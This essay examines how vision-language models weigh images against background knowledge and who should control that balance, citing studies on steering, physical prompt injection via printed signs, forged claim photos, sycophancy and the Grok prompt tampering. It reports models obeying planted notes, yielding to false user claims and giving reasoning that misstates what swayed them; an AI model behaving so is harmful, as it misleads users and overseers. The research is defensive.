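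The same person would have just as much trouble noticing a bad setting that a developer had chosen, so the objection doesn't in itself favor fixed settings. But it is a reason for developers and app makers to use photos taken by blind people to test any choices they offer. Users could then pick between something like "read exactly" and "best guess", and hear how often each had been wrong on medicine labels. "Read exactly" would still depend on the model recognizing when it can't read a label, and in the diary study GPT-4o gave confident answers about text that nobody could have read.

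## Whether the balance can be set reliably

Whoever sets the balance between the image and background knowledge needs a control that works. A "read exactly" setting doesn't help if the model still guesses. In tests, mostly on small open models, researchers have tried instructing the model, training it further and changing its activations with a steering vector. Each method can shift the balance, but none does so reliably.

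### One picture, two instructions

Li and colleagues designed a test that a model can pass only by following instructions. One item shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The model is given the instruction "Consider only the image to answer the question", then asked "What is the Eiffel Tower surrounded by?", and should answer "desert". It then gets the same picture and question with the instruction "Ignore the image", and should answer "cityscape". The model passes the item only if both answers are right, and pair accuracy is the share of items it passes.

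Pair accuracy is a demanding measure because a model that always followed the picture would get half of the individual answers right but have a pair accuracy of zero. Flipping a coin for each answer would give a pair accuracy of 25%.

The full test has 3,049 items. About half concern an object's surroundings and similar facts, and the rest concern color, number, size and weight. Li and colleagues ran it on six open models, the largest with about nine billion weights. They mainly compared the probabilities each model gave to the two candidate answers, so writing "emerald" instead of "green" did not lower a model's score.

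With instructions alone, average pair accuracy was 14.7%, which is worse than flipping coins. The models gave the picture's answer 45.7% of the time when told to consider only the image, and the usual answer 68.9% of the time when told to ignore it. Since the scoring allows only two answers, subtraction shows what happened on the other items:

| Source and control | Obeyed both instructions | Followed the source both times | Gave the usual answer both times | Did the opposite both times |
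|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, instructions only | 14.7% | 31.0% | 54.2% | 0.1% |
| Picture, after further training | 52.7% | 9.8% | 35.7% | 1.8% |
| Picture, steering vector | 37.7% | 17.0% | 39.9% | 5.4% |
| Sentence, instructions only | 43.4% | 30.5% | 26.1% | 0.0% |

On 85% of the items, reversing the instruction did not change the answer. The instructions were usually too weak to affect it, rather than misunderstood, because the models almost never did the opposite of what they were asked.

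When Li and colleagues required the exact expected wording, the scores fell to 8.2% with instructions, 35.9% after training and 17.9% with the vector. The three methods ranked in the same order, but a product that fills in forms would have to meet something closer to this stricter standard.

### The evidence survives

If a model failed to detect the desert in the image, no instruction could make it report the desert, and only better image processing would help. Li and colleagues' redrawn animals largely rule out this explanation for coarse features such as leg count.

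The network that drew the pictures was trained only on ordinary photographs, none of which showed an animal with an extra leg, so any extra leg it drew should have come from the model's activations. Two people counted the legs and found the altered number in 93% to 98% of the pictures, depending on the model, although all three models scored close to zero when asked about the legs. In smaller samples, altered colors, sizes and weights survived 92% to 98% of the time. Fine textures did not survive as well, so the result may not extend to a hairline crack in a kettle.

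The experiment shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model can easily use it. A network trained to extract a leg count may find it in activations that the model itself can't turn into the word "five". Still, the result makes it reasonable to look for a control inside the model, since the information it would act on is there.

### Why a sentence is easier to follow

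Li and colleagues repeated the test with a sentence in place of each picture, such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by the iceberg." When told to rely on the sentence, the models did so 73.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for pictures. When told to ignore it, they succeeded 69.5% of the time, almost the same as the 68.9% for pictures.

The model can copy the word "iceberg" from a sentence. With a picture, it has to find the relevant part and put it into words, and for some questions it also has to count or compare. The difference was largest for counting, where pair accuracy was 60.4% with sentences and 2.8% with pictures. For color, which a model can identify more directly, pair accuracy was 49.1% with sentences and 32.8% with pictures. Similarly, Minder and colleagues found, using text alone, that models followed a passage better when it stated the answer than when they had to infer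 it.

The two scores for ignoring a source are so close because the model only has to recall what it learned in training, which is the same whichever source it ignores.

However, those scores overstate how well the models handle pictures, because a model gets credit for ignoring a picture that it would not have followed anyway. The more informative figures cover only the items on which the models followed the source when asked. On those items, the models ignored the source on request 59% of the time when it was a sentence, but only 32% of the time when it was a picture. The models therefore have more trouble using pictures than sentences on request, and more trouble ignoring a picture once they do use it.

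Anyone can avoid the second difficulty by leaving the picture out. A user who wants to know the usual color of watermelons can ask without attaching the photo, and an operator's software can leave it out automatically. A newspaper's photo checker could ask what color shirt Zidane is wearing in the picture, then send a separate request, without the picture, asking what color France wore in that match. The first request still depends on the model answering from the picture, and no similar step removes what it learned in training.

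In all three model families that Li and colleagues tested, the larger version had a wider gap between sentences and pictures than the smaller one. In the Qwen3.5 family, the gap grew from 18 percentage points to 56.

### Firmer instructions and longer reasoning

The instructions may have been badly worded, or the models may have needed time to think, since Li and colleagues made them answer immediately. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, tested both possibilities on one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Their collection has 4,500 questions about pictures of rare but possible things. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and the question is what he wrote.

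Researchers first asked a model each question without the picture, then added the picture and counted how often the model repeated an answer that the picture contradicted. It did so 42.7% of the time. Telling the model to focus on the image lowered the rate only to 40.6%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the rate to 47.7%, perhaps because long written reasoning gives the model more text to build on, so it relies even less on the picture.

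Reasoning made less difference in another test. Vankadaru and DuTell tested four open models on a sample of their odd scenes, with and without reasoning, and between 92% and 96% of the answers stayed the same. So reasoning doesn't look like a reliable fix in models of this size, although we can't infer much from either experiment about the larger commercial models, which have been trained far more to reason.

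### What further training changes

Training worked best in Li and colleagues' comparison, raising pair accuracy from 14.7% to 52.7% after 1,136 examples. All the examples came from the category about surroundings and similar facts, but the models also improved on subjects outside the training. On color, pair accuracy approached 80%. The models had evidently learned something general about obeying such instructions.

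The models improved least on number and weight. One weight question shows a pencil and a basketball on a balance scale. To follow the picture, a model has to read the scale and accept an answer that contradicts what it knows about basketballs. Training on what surrounds the Eiffel Tower doesn't teach it to do that. A scan reader would need help with number in a case of fused kidneys, so a developer could not train on easy material and assume the effect would carry over to medicine.

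Training can probably achieve well above 52.7%, because a developer could use many more than 1,136 examples and include the difficult subjects. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, made models rely less on the wording of questions and on memorized knowledge, including on kinds of material not covered in training.

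Training can, however, change what a model expects to see rather than how much it relies on the picture. Ma and colleagues compared three training methods on the same Qwen model. The most effective one reduced the rate of repeated answers from 42.7% to 32.1%, but the number of questions the model answered "correctly" without seeing the picture rose from 147 to 385. The model had apparently begun to expect strange things, which would be a problem if most of the pictures it sees are ordinary.

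Their own method avoided most of this. They looked for expectations that the model held with at least 90% confidence, then trained it on written descriptions of real exceptions, without pictures. The share of conflicts in which the model repeated its expected answer fell substantially but was still 35.1%, and the number of correct answers without a picture barely changed, at 154. In the weighing formula, this method lowers the prior log-odds without changing the weight on the image.

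### How researchers find a steering vector

Minder and colleagues developed a way to find a steering vector for text. Their examples pair a false passage, such as "The capital of France is London", with a question about the capital of France. The right answer is "London" if the instruction is to follow the passage and "Paris" if it is to ignore it.

The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, until it reliably obeyed instructions to answer either from a passage or from its background knowledge. This gave them clean examples of both behaviors to compare. They then ran the trained model twice on the same passage and question, with opposite instructions. During the second run, they replaced the output of some attention layers with the output from the first. If the answer changed, for example from "Paris" to "London", those layers must have carried the instruction's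 effect. Replacing the output of layers 12 to 16, around the middle of the network, was enough to switch the answer in either direction.

Next, they looked for a single direction in the activations after layer 16. A program started with a trial direction and swapped only the part of the activations along it between the two runs. It then adjusted the direction over many examples until this swap was enough to produce the other run's answer.

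Once they had the direction, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along the direction by hand. As a simplified example, suppose the activations are just two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction corresponds to the second. Setting the value to −6 changes the activations to (3, −6). The 3, which might represent that the question is about France, stays the same. The real model has thousands of numbers at each layer. Setting the value to 6 made the model follow the passage, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory.

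The trained model had a pair accuracy of 95% with written instructions and 83% with the vector alone. With the same vector, the standard version of Llama, which never had the special training, reached 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The researchers found similar directions in two other model families. But the raw version of Llama, which had not learned to follow instructions, scored 0% with the vector unless the prompt also contained worked examples.

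### Steering toward the picture

Golovanevsky and colleagues used a simpler method for pictures. Their vector is the average difference between the "this" and "most" questions, and it requires no training or search for a direction. They tested it on three models with about seven billion weights each.

When the models had wrongly answered from background knowledge, adding the vector switched an average of 92.5% of their color answers and 74.6% of their size answers to match the picture. Subtracting the vector to steer the other way was less effective, restoring the usual answer in only 46% to 57% of the color questions and 28% to 52% of the size questions, depending on the model.

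These percentages cover only questions that the models had first got wrong. The models already answered more than 80% of the "this" questions correctly, so the vector's 92.5% success rate applies only to the remaining minority. It does not measure how many correct answers the vector would make wrong. A vector that always pushes the model toward the picture would do so even when the user asks about strawberries in general, so something else, such as the operator's software, has to determine when to apply it.

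The paired test detects this problem because it requires both answers. Li and colleagues used Minder and colleagues' method to find a direction in each of their six trained models, then applied it to the original, untrained versions. Pair accuracy was 37.7% without any written instruction, more than twice the 14.7% reached with instructions.

Steering in a random direction scored 5.9%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that random steering disrupts the model, since it is below 14.7%. That seems too strong, because without an instruction or a vector the model would receive identical input both times, give the same answer twice and score zero. But the comparison does show that the direction of steering matters.

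Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model*, also found that steering could work better than instructions when a picture and a written passage conflict. One model gave the picture's answer 15% of the time with no intervention, 32% with instructions and 48% with a steering vector. Steering toward the passage had less of an advantage. In a second model, it produced the passage's answer 64% of the time, compared with 63% for a few worked examples in the prompt.

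They also had to choose the vector's strength carefully. A weak vector had no noticeable effect, and one that was too strong produced repetitive, meaningless text. This limits how far anyone can shift the balance. Minder and colleagues and Li and colleagues each used two values, one for following the source and one for ignoring it. An operator that wanted the image to count for 20% more would need evidence that intermediate values had predictable effects.

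### Turning up the attention heads

Vankadaru and DuTell tried to strengthen the image evidence. They took the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the answer the image supported and tripled how far each head's output departed from its average. On odd scenes not used to choose the heads, this recovered 12% to 33% of the cases where the models had overridden the image.

Turning up the heads worked less well on a second collection of conflicts, where it recovered 2.5% to 18.2%. On four of the nine models, at least one random selection of heads did as well or better. Turning up the heads also made some right answers wrong. LLaVA-1.5, for example, had followed the picture in 138 of the 300 conflicts in the second collection. The change corrected about 13 of the other 162 answers but lost about 11 of the 138, a net gain of about two.

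Vankadaru and DuTell then turned the heads up only when the model's intermediate results suggested that it was about to follow its prior. This should have protected the answers that were already right, but it reliably improved results on both collections in only one of the nine models.

Ma and colleagues got a similar result with a less selective version. They increased their Qwen model's attention to every part of the picture, and the rate of repeated answers fell only from 42.7% to 42.1%.

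These results are much weaker than Golovanevsky and colleagues' 92.5%, partly because an odd scene is harder than a plain blue strawberry on a white background. The methods probably also do different things. The steering vector is the difference between asking about "this" and asking about "most", so adding it may change which question the model answers. Turning up a head only multiplies the evidence it already carries, so even tripling it adds little when that evidence is weak. If so, steering vectors are better suited to settling what an ambiguous request means than to correcting a model that gives pictures too little weight.

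Vankadaru and DuTell also tried two corrections on ordinary photographs. Each yes-or-no question came with two photographs, and the answer was yes for one and no for the other, so a model that ignored the photographs would get one wrong. Three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 percentage points less accurate when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without it. Steering the models' attention made almost no difference. Adding a direction based on the answer they gave without a photograph improved accuracy when the photograph contradicted that answer but reduced it on the other photographs, and overall accuracy fell slightly. On these questions, the models' expectation was mostly a general habit of saying yes or no, which a control designed for pictures of blue strawberries may not help with.

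### What each party can reach

The developer can use all of these controls, including training, which is the strongest. It could also find a steering vector and let customers choose between two values, without giving them access to anything else. Li and colleagues' training helped, but the models still failed to follow the picture in 37.5% of the conflicts where the instruction told them to. A default that fails that often might still be useful for shopping, but that failure rate is too high for a hard limit, such as a rule that a scan reader must always follow the scan.

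An operator that rents a model can usually change only the system prompt, which was the weakest control in these experiments. If the developer allows further training, a hospital with enough scans could teach the model about rare anatomy. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers can do everything the researchers did. Finding a vector with Li and colleagues' method requires further training and access to the model's activations, but using one requires only the access. One hospital could therefore find a vector for an open model and share it with others that run the same model. Each hospital would have to test the vector again after changing models, because it is specific to one model's activations.

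Pair accuracy also demands more than some operators need. A scan reader only has to follow the image, and a tool that answers general questions only has to ignore it. For a product that does just one of these jobs, the relevant measure is the score for that job. The scores for following the image were 45.7% with instructions, 62.5% after training and 54.7% with the vector, so even by this easier standard, none of the three methods is reliable enough for a scan reader yet.

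Users need more flexible control than anyone else, but they have the least access to the model. Someone might ask about the watermelon in a photo and then about watermelons in general, and expect the model to switch from the photo to its background knowledge. Pair accuracy measures whether a model can do this. Unless users run an open model themselves, they can only change their wording, leave out the picture or use the product's buttons. A button labeled "best guess" may only add a sentence to the prompt, in which case it will be no more reliable than that sentence. Copilot Studio's switch for general knowledge is also unreliable, since it lets some of that knowledge through when it is off.

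The poor results for instructions therefore count against operator and user control more than against developer control, at least in small models. But the developer could train a model to follow other people's choices, so these results don't show that the developer should choose the balance.

### A test for the newest models

All the experiments with steering and paired instructions on images used small open models. Commercial models may well follow instructions better, but the evidence on them is less direct. The three commercial models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested nearly always followed the picture. Ma and colleagues tested slightly older commercial models on their harder collection. GPT-5.5 repeated its expected answer in 26% of the conflicts, Gemini 3 Flash in 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. The open models ranged from 30% to 72%.

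In Ma and colleagues' overall figures, the largest model in each of the six open families repeated its expected answer less often than the smallest. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate fell from 52% to 30%. Size seems to help models notice what a picture shows, though Ma and colleagues write that larger models are not reliably better, and that holds for some subjects. Neither test asked a commercial model to ignore a picture, so we can't tell from them whether such a model can switch between the picture and its background knowledge on request.

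Li and colleagues' stricter scoring needs only a model's written answers, so outsiders could apply it to a commercial model. The full test would take about 6,100 requests, compared with roughly 2,500 per model in Vankadaru and DuTell's experiment. It would be more useful if it also included medical scans and worded each instruction several ways, since an operator can't predict how users will phrase a request. Adding ordinary pictures would help catch a model that follows the instruction by reporting oddities that aren't there.

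A high average would not be enough. If a model changed sources correctly on nearly every color question but only half of the counting questions, a shop asking about colors could rely on instructions, but a hospital asking for counts could not. To be reasonably confident that failures are below 1% for a particular use, an operator would need to test about 300 relevant conflicts without a failure. A commercial model that passed this test on counts and scans, without becoming worse on ordinary pictures, would remove the technical objection to letting operators and users choose by instruction. If it failed, its developer would next train it on the same kinds of conflict and repeat the test with new pictures. If it still failed, no one could promise a reliable balance through the model alone, and uses such as scan reading would need a separate check by a person or another program.

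## How each arrangement can be manipulated

In ordinary use, people sometimes have a reason to make the model fail, which reliability tests usually don't account for. A stranger can put a misleading label or a forged photo in front of the camera. Someone who controls the balance setting can use it to harm the people who rely on the product, and a user can persuade the model to disregard what it sees.

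### Misleading labels and forged photos

Words in a picture can make a model misidentify the object shown. On *SCAM*, a test described in *Not What You Asked For* (2026), misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 vision-language models. A balance setting is little help here, because the object and the false label are both in the picture, and giving the image more weight strengthens both.

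Forged photos are a bigger problem for businesses, many of which now accept a picture in place of the thing itself. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, lists banks that accept images of checks, employers that accept photographed receipts and insurers that pay for damage they have seen only in photos. *Aviva stops ‘record levels of claims fraud’ as AI is abused* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that the insurer stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025 as fraudsters used more AI-generated images and documents. Forter, which sells fraud prevention, says that AI-generated damage claims are the fastest-growing kind of returns abuse (Retail Gazette, *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams*, 2026) and that it stopped an $800,000 fraud ring that claimed refunds with manipulated pictures of broken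 goods (Home of Direct Commerce, *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising*, 2026). Forter profits from concern about fraud, so its figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

Forgery limits how much any photo can prove. Suppose 200 of a shop's deliveries arrive broken, and all 200 customers send a genuine photo of the damage. Another 50 customers, whose goods arrived intact, send a forged one. The chance that a photo of damage is genuine is 200 / 250, or 80%, however clearly it shows a crack. If 200 customers send forgeries instead of 50, the chance falls to 50%.

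Forgery limits how strongly a photo can count as evidence in the weighing formula. If 50 of the 9,800 customers with undamaged goods send forged photos, a photo of damage can favor real damage by at most 196 to 1. If 200 do, the limit is 49 to 1. A sharper picture can't raise the limit, because forged pictures can be just as sharp.

The limit on how much a photo can prove differs between shops and can fall quickly when a new image generator appears. A developer that had fixed the balance between images and background knowledge before forgery became easy would leave every shop too trusting of photos at the same time. Operators can measure their own forgery rates by asking some customers to send the goods back, which is a good reason to let them adjust how much a photo counts as proof.

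Relying more on background knowledge would help a different group of cheats. Vo and colleagues found that models tend to give the usual stripe count for an altered logo, so a marketplace that used a model to look for counterfeit shoes might approve a pair with four stripes.

### Believing a sign and obeying it

A robot should probably believe a note that says the paint on a table is wet, but it has no reason to obey a stranger's note telling it to drop what it is holding. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules draw this distinction, but in experiments, slightly older models did not always follow it.

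In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and colored baskets, and added printed notes. They then asked three models to plan where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. The notes diverted GPT-4o in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. When a model followed a note, its explanation nearly always mentioned the note, but models also mentioned many notes they then ignored. Reading a note and obeying it are therefore separate steps, so a developer could try to stop a model from obeying notes while still letting it read them.

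Misleading signs can also manipulate vehicles and drones. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that such signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts against drones tracking an object, 81.8% against driverless cars and 68.1% against drones making an emergency landing. The drones were simulated, and the driving tests used real road photos and a small robot car in a university building. The researchers tested GPT-4o and an open model, InternVL, so these are not success rates for cars now on the road.

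Text planted in a scene can mislead smart glasses, which is more dangerous for blind users who rely on them. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on scenes from more than 200 real places. At the highest rates measured, planted text changed the answers in 96% of simulated attempts and 60% of attempts in real settings. A blind wearer who hears that a staircase is flat ground may take a step, because they can't look down to check as a sighted wearer could.

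One defense is to make the model ignore all writing, though it would then miss useful signs. Samarakoon and colleagues found that simple measures, such as masking text before the model receives the picture, made the notes much less effective. They warn that the same measures could stop a robot from reading labels it needs.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents that edit photos or handle household objects. They added either a helpful notice, such as a warning that a microwave was out of use, or a misleading one. With no added defense, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading notices and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. An agent like this would be hard to hijack, but it would also use the microwave despite the warning.

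Chang and colleagues then split the work into three steps: listing the writing in the scene, judging whether to act on it, and making a plan. GPT-5 now followed 97% of the helpful notices and still none of the misleading ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 9.3% to 98% on helpful notices and fell from 11.5% to 3.3% on misleading ones. The method worked less well with a small DeepSeek model, which followed only 38% of the helpful notices.

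This defense doesn't require anyone to choose between the image and background knowledge. A developer could build the judging step into its models and refuse to let operators remove it, although operators would still need some say in which signs the models obey. A warehouse, for example, may want its robots to obey signs its own staff put up.

### Symbols that sway unrelated answers

Pictures can also influence a model without showing anything false or containing an instruction. *A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of simple colored symbols. The researchers gave three models a standard programming exercise that can be solved equally well with recursion, in which a piece of code calls itself, or with a loop. Each request included a picture of a symbol unrelated to the exercise.

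Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never used recursion without a picture, but both used it in all 20 attempts when shown a red heart. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it 40% of the time without a picture and 90% with a yellow check mark. Written descriptions of the symbols usually had little effect, and random noise and ordinary photographs had almost none. The symbols also affected tasks other than programming. With blue triangles, for instance, Gemini's and GPT-5.4's answers favored winter over summer.

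In these trials, the researchers had told the models to look at the picture, which may have made the symbol seem relevant. But when the researchers added symbols without mentioning them, the most effective ones still raised use of recursion by 100 percentage points in Claude, 60 in Gemini and 50 in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's written reasoning never mentioned these symbols.

When the researchers did draw attention to the picture, 71.5% of Gemini's reasoning texts described the symbol as irrelevant, even though these were symbols that had changed its rate of recursion by at least 10 percentage points. That figure probably overstates how often these explanations were wrong. Ten points is only two answers in 20, which can easily happen by chance. And if a symbol raises recursion from 40% to 74%, more than half of the recursive answers would probably have been recursive without it. GPT-5.4 made the opposite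 mistake. When a symbol had no effect, 74.7% of the model's reasoning texts attributed the choice to it, so neither model's explanations are a good guide to what influenced its answers.

Tartaglini and colleagues didn't test whether symbols change what a model says a picture shows. If symbols do, a sticker on a parcel or a logo in the corner of a scan could alter an answer without anyone intending it, and it isn't obvious that any balance between the image and background knowledge would prevent this. The effects mostly differed from model to model, so an operator would have to test its model on the kind of pictures it uses, and test again if either changed.

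### The change to Grok's instructions

The people who run a model can change its answers more directly than any outsider. xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, it began bringing up the discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

xAI said that someone had altered the chatbot's system prompt in the early hours of May 14 without authorization. According to the company's statement, carried by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's policies. Grok itself told users that its instructions required it to accept the claim as real. Chatbots are unreliable witnesses to their own instructions, but this account fits what xAI confirmed. The company did not name the person responsible.

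xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt, and whoever made this one got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. The company promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

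It was the second such incident in three months. In February, xAI also blamed an unauthorized change after Grok briefly censored certain sources. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI later reversed other changes to the prompt after Grok gave racist responses. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders see bad instructions but doesn't stop the company from adding them.

The Grok incident concerned text, but a model told to accept a political claim as true could also dismiss genuine photos that contradict it. People noticed the change to Grok because the chatbot raised the subject where it was irrelevant. They would be much less likely to notice an instruction to doubt photos of one kind of event. If someone made such a change by retraining the model or adding a steering vector, it wouldn't appear in the published prompt.

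xAI was both the developer and the operator of Grok on X. Giving other businesses and users a balance setting would not have taken away its power to rewrite the prompt. This kind of abuse is therefore possible under every arrangement in which a developer runs the model.

### A shop that discounts its customers' photos

Operators can have a financial reason to misuse the balance between what an AI sees and what it already knows. There seems to be no reported case of a business doing this with photos, so the following example is hypothetical.

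Suppose the shop that received 200 genuine photos of damage and 50 forged ones sells kettles for $80. It adjusts its model to rely heavily on the expectation that goods arrive intact, and the model then rejects half of the genuine claims and half of the forged ones. The shop saves $10,000, of which $2,000 would have gone to forgers and $8,000 to customers with broken kettles. Each of those customers receives a message saying that their photo doesn't show any damage.

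The shop could plausibly excuse this as fraud prevention. Easy refunds depend on the assumption that a customer's photo shows the actual product, and generative AI has undermined that assumption, according to Practical Ecommerce. Honest claims are also getting harder to recognize. EMARKETER's *AI is both helping and hindering retailers’ battle against fraud* cites a Riskified report that about half of consumers now use AI tools to help prepare return or refund claims. An outsider would need the shop's settings and its records of inspected goods to tell whether it was acting out of greed or caution.

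As with the resort shop, a developer could limit this abuse by letting the operator decide only how to act on the model's reading of the photo. The shop would then have to tell the customer that it suspected a forgery, and the customer could answer by offering to return the kettle.

Letting customers choose the setting would solve the problem for the honest ones, but the 50 forgers would all set the model to rely on their photos. In Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026), 36% of 1,000 US consumers said they would consider editing a photo or document for an insurance claim. User control works badly when the user gains from a wrong answer and best when the user is harmed by one, as when a blind person uses the model to read a label.

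### Users who deny what the picture shows

Users can also influence a model by telling it something false. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) measured it in five models, using questions about clocks, mathematical figures, medical images and photos of people. They kept only the questions a model had answered correctly, then asked them again with a false claim added.

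When the user flatly stated a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash changed 31% of its correct answers to match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 60% and GPT-5.4 Mini changed 79%. The other two models fell in between. Every model changed fewer answers when the user expressed great confidence in the wrong answer. Four models changed 10% to 25%, and Mistral Small 4 changed 53%.

The models deferred to false claims most often on pathology images, which are pictures of tissue used to diagnose disease. When the false claim came in reply to the model's first answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning deferred to it in 96% of these cases and GPT-5.4 Mini's in 87%.

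Those results are less alarming than they look, because the models did poorly on the pathology questions to begin with. The questions had yes-or-no answers, and the five models had got between 53% and 66% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of the "correct" answers were probably luck. Suppose a model is 55% sure of its answer, and the people who contradict it are right 80% of the time. Its answer then has only a 23% chance of being right, so it should switch. A better test would use images that the model can read confidently. The mathematical figures come closer to this, since guessing is less likely to succeed there, and the models' reasoning still gave way in 42% of those cases on average.

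*PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) gave five models both true and false hints about 2,003 questions. False hints turned right answers into wrong ones on 5% of the questions for GPT-5, 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23% for Janus-Pro, a small open model. For Janus-Pro, that was nearly half of the questions it had got right. True hints raised GPT-5's accuracy from 73% to 81%. On picture puzzles, Qwen-VL-Max scored 43% without a hint, 100% with a true one and 3% with a false one, so it was evidently repeating the user's answer almost every time.

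A model that never yielded to users would be safe from their false claims but would also reject good corrections, such as those from a blind user who knows what is in her own cupboard. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when users disputed models' moral judgments about images. The models that were better at correcting their mistakes also introduced more new ones. Open models yielded in 33.5% to 42.9% of cases on average, and proprietary models in 7.3% to 16.4%. Size alone doesn't explain such differences. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, in a test on videos, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights was easier to mislead than several models with 7 billion.

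A user's claim is a third source of evidence, alongside the picture and the model's background knowledge. A developer could set the weight of the image perfectly and still sell a model that gives in to anyone who contradicts it. If users set the balance by talking to the model, it has to distinguish a choice about how to answer, such as "Use what you know about this brand," from a claim that may be false, such as "there is no mold on that cheese." A button outside the conversation would let users make that choice without putting pressure on the model's reading of the picture.

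If a false claim could harm someone else, an operator can have the model read the picture before it receives the user's message. The operator's software would store that reading and compare it with the final answer. Showing the model its earlier reasoning may not be enough. Islam and colleagues left the false claim in place and tried this with three models, on cases where every kind of pressure had worked. It restored the right answer in 79.2% of mathematical cases but only 31.4% of pathology cases.

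### One target or many

If a developer fixes the balance for everyone, an attacker can buy access to the same model, practice on it in private, and then use the methods that worked to attack any business that runs it. Variety between models offers some protection. Chang and colleagues used full access to one open model's internals to alter images, which then misled that model in 85% to 94% of cases. The same images misled a second open model at most 14% of the time and GPT-4o about 1% of the time.

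Different balance settings on one model may protect much less, because most of what the attacker exploited would stay the same. Nobody seems to have tested this. Variety also matters less for attacks in plain language. Some of the notes that Samarakoon and colleagues printed worked on all three of their models, presumably because all three could read them.

Letting businesses adjust the setting gives more people the chance to cause harm. Suppose 20 employees of a developer can change the balance for 5,000 businesses, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of abusing that power or being tricked into misusing it. That is 0.002 incidents a year, each affecting 5,000 businesses, or an average of 10 affected businesses a year. Now suppose two people at each business can also change its own setting, with the same odds. These 10,000 people cause about one incident a year, which affects one business.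 Because the developer's employees keep their power, incidents become about 500 times as common, but the average number of businesses affected rises only from 10 to 11 a year.

Two of those assumptions could easily be wrong. A business that profits from rejecting claims is much more likely to abuse its setting than a random employee. If one operator in 100 did so each year, 50 businesses would be affected, five times as many as through the developer. How long an abuse takes to discover also matters. xAI publicly explained the change to Grok two days after it happened, partly because so many people had seen the results. A single shop's customers rarely compare their refusals, so its abuse might last for years.

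An experiment could help settle whether varying the balance between what a model sees and what it already knows protects against manipulation. Researchers would give one model several balance settings, develop misleading labels, forged photos and false claims against one setting, and then try them on the others. They would also need to include genuine pictures of unusual things and true corrections from users, because otherwise a model that ignored all new evidence would score best. If the attacks worked nearly as well on every setting, variety would offer little protection, and the argument that a shared setting gives attackers a single target would be much weaker.

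The risk of abuse by insiders and operators is harder to test in a laboratory. Measuring it would require records from many companies of who changed a setting without authority or to deceive customers, how many people the change affected and how long it lasted. Giving operators control as well would do little harm if the records showed that their abuses were rare and brief. But if many shops were quietly rejecting good photos, developers would have a strong reason to set how a model reports what it sees and let operators decide only what to do next.

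## Whether anyone can tell afterwards which source was followed

Suppose an AI model reading a scan enters "two" for the number of kidneys, and a surgeon later finds a single fused one. The entry doesn't show whether the model overrode clear evidence in the scan or the scan was too blurred to show the fusion.

To find out what happened, an investigator needs an audit trail, a record that lets an outsider reconstruct what a system did and who configured it. Such a record would also help expose a shop that quietly sets its system to give customers' photos less weight.

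### One disputed answer, with and without a record

A useful audit trail would record the picture as the model received it, the exact model version, and the setting in force, including the wording of the system prompt and the question. It would also record who chose the setting and when, the model's answer, and whether the system detected a conflict.

The picture "as the model received it" can differ a great deal from the original. Three of the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels wide. If a scan is 2,048 pixels wide, each pixel in a 336-pixel-wide copy stands for about 37 in the original. A hospital that kept only the original could show an investigator a fine detail that never reached the model.

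Suppose the scan reader gave its answer in March and the surgeon found the fused kidney in July. Without an audit trail, the hospital has only the original scan and the answer "two". The software firm runs the scan again and gets "one", which seems to clear its product. But the developer released a new version of the model in May, and the firm rewrote its system prompt in June. Nobody can tell which change, if either, corrected the answer. The March error may have been chance, since many models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on another try.

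With an audit trail, the investigator can load the March version of the model, the March prompt and the shrunken scan, and ask the question 20 times. Suppose the model answers "two" 19 times, so bad luck is unlikely. The log also shows that on February 20 an engineer at the software firm deleted a warning about rare anatomy. When the investigator restores the warning, the model answers "one" in 15 of 20 runs. When she leaves the warning out but uses a sharper copy of the scan, it answers "one" in 8 of 20. Both the deletion and the shrinking seem to have contributed, the deletion more than the shrinking. The hospital can now make a specific complaint to the firm.

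This only works if the developer keeps old versions available. If it has retired the March model, the hospital can still learn who deleted the warning but can't test whether the deletion changed the answer.

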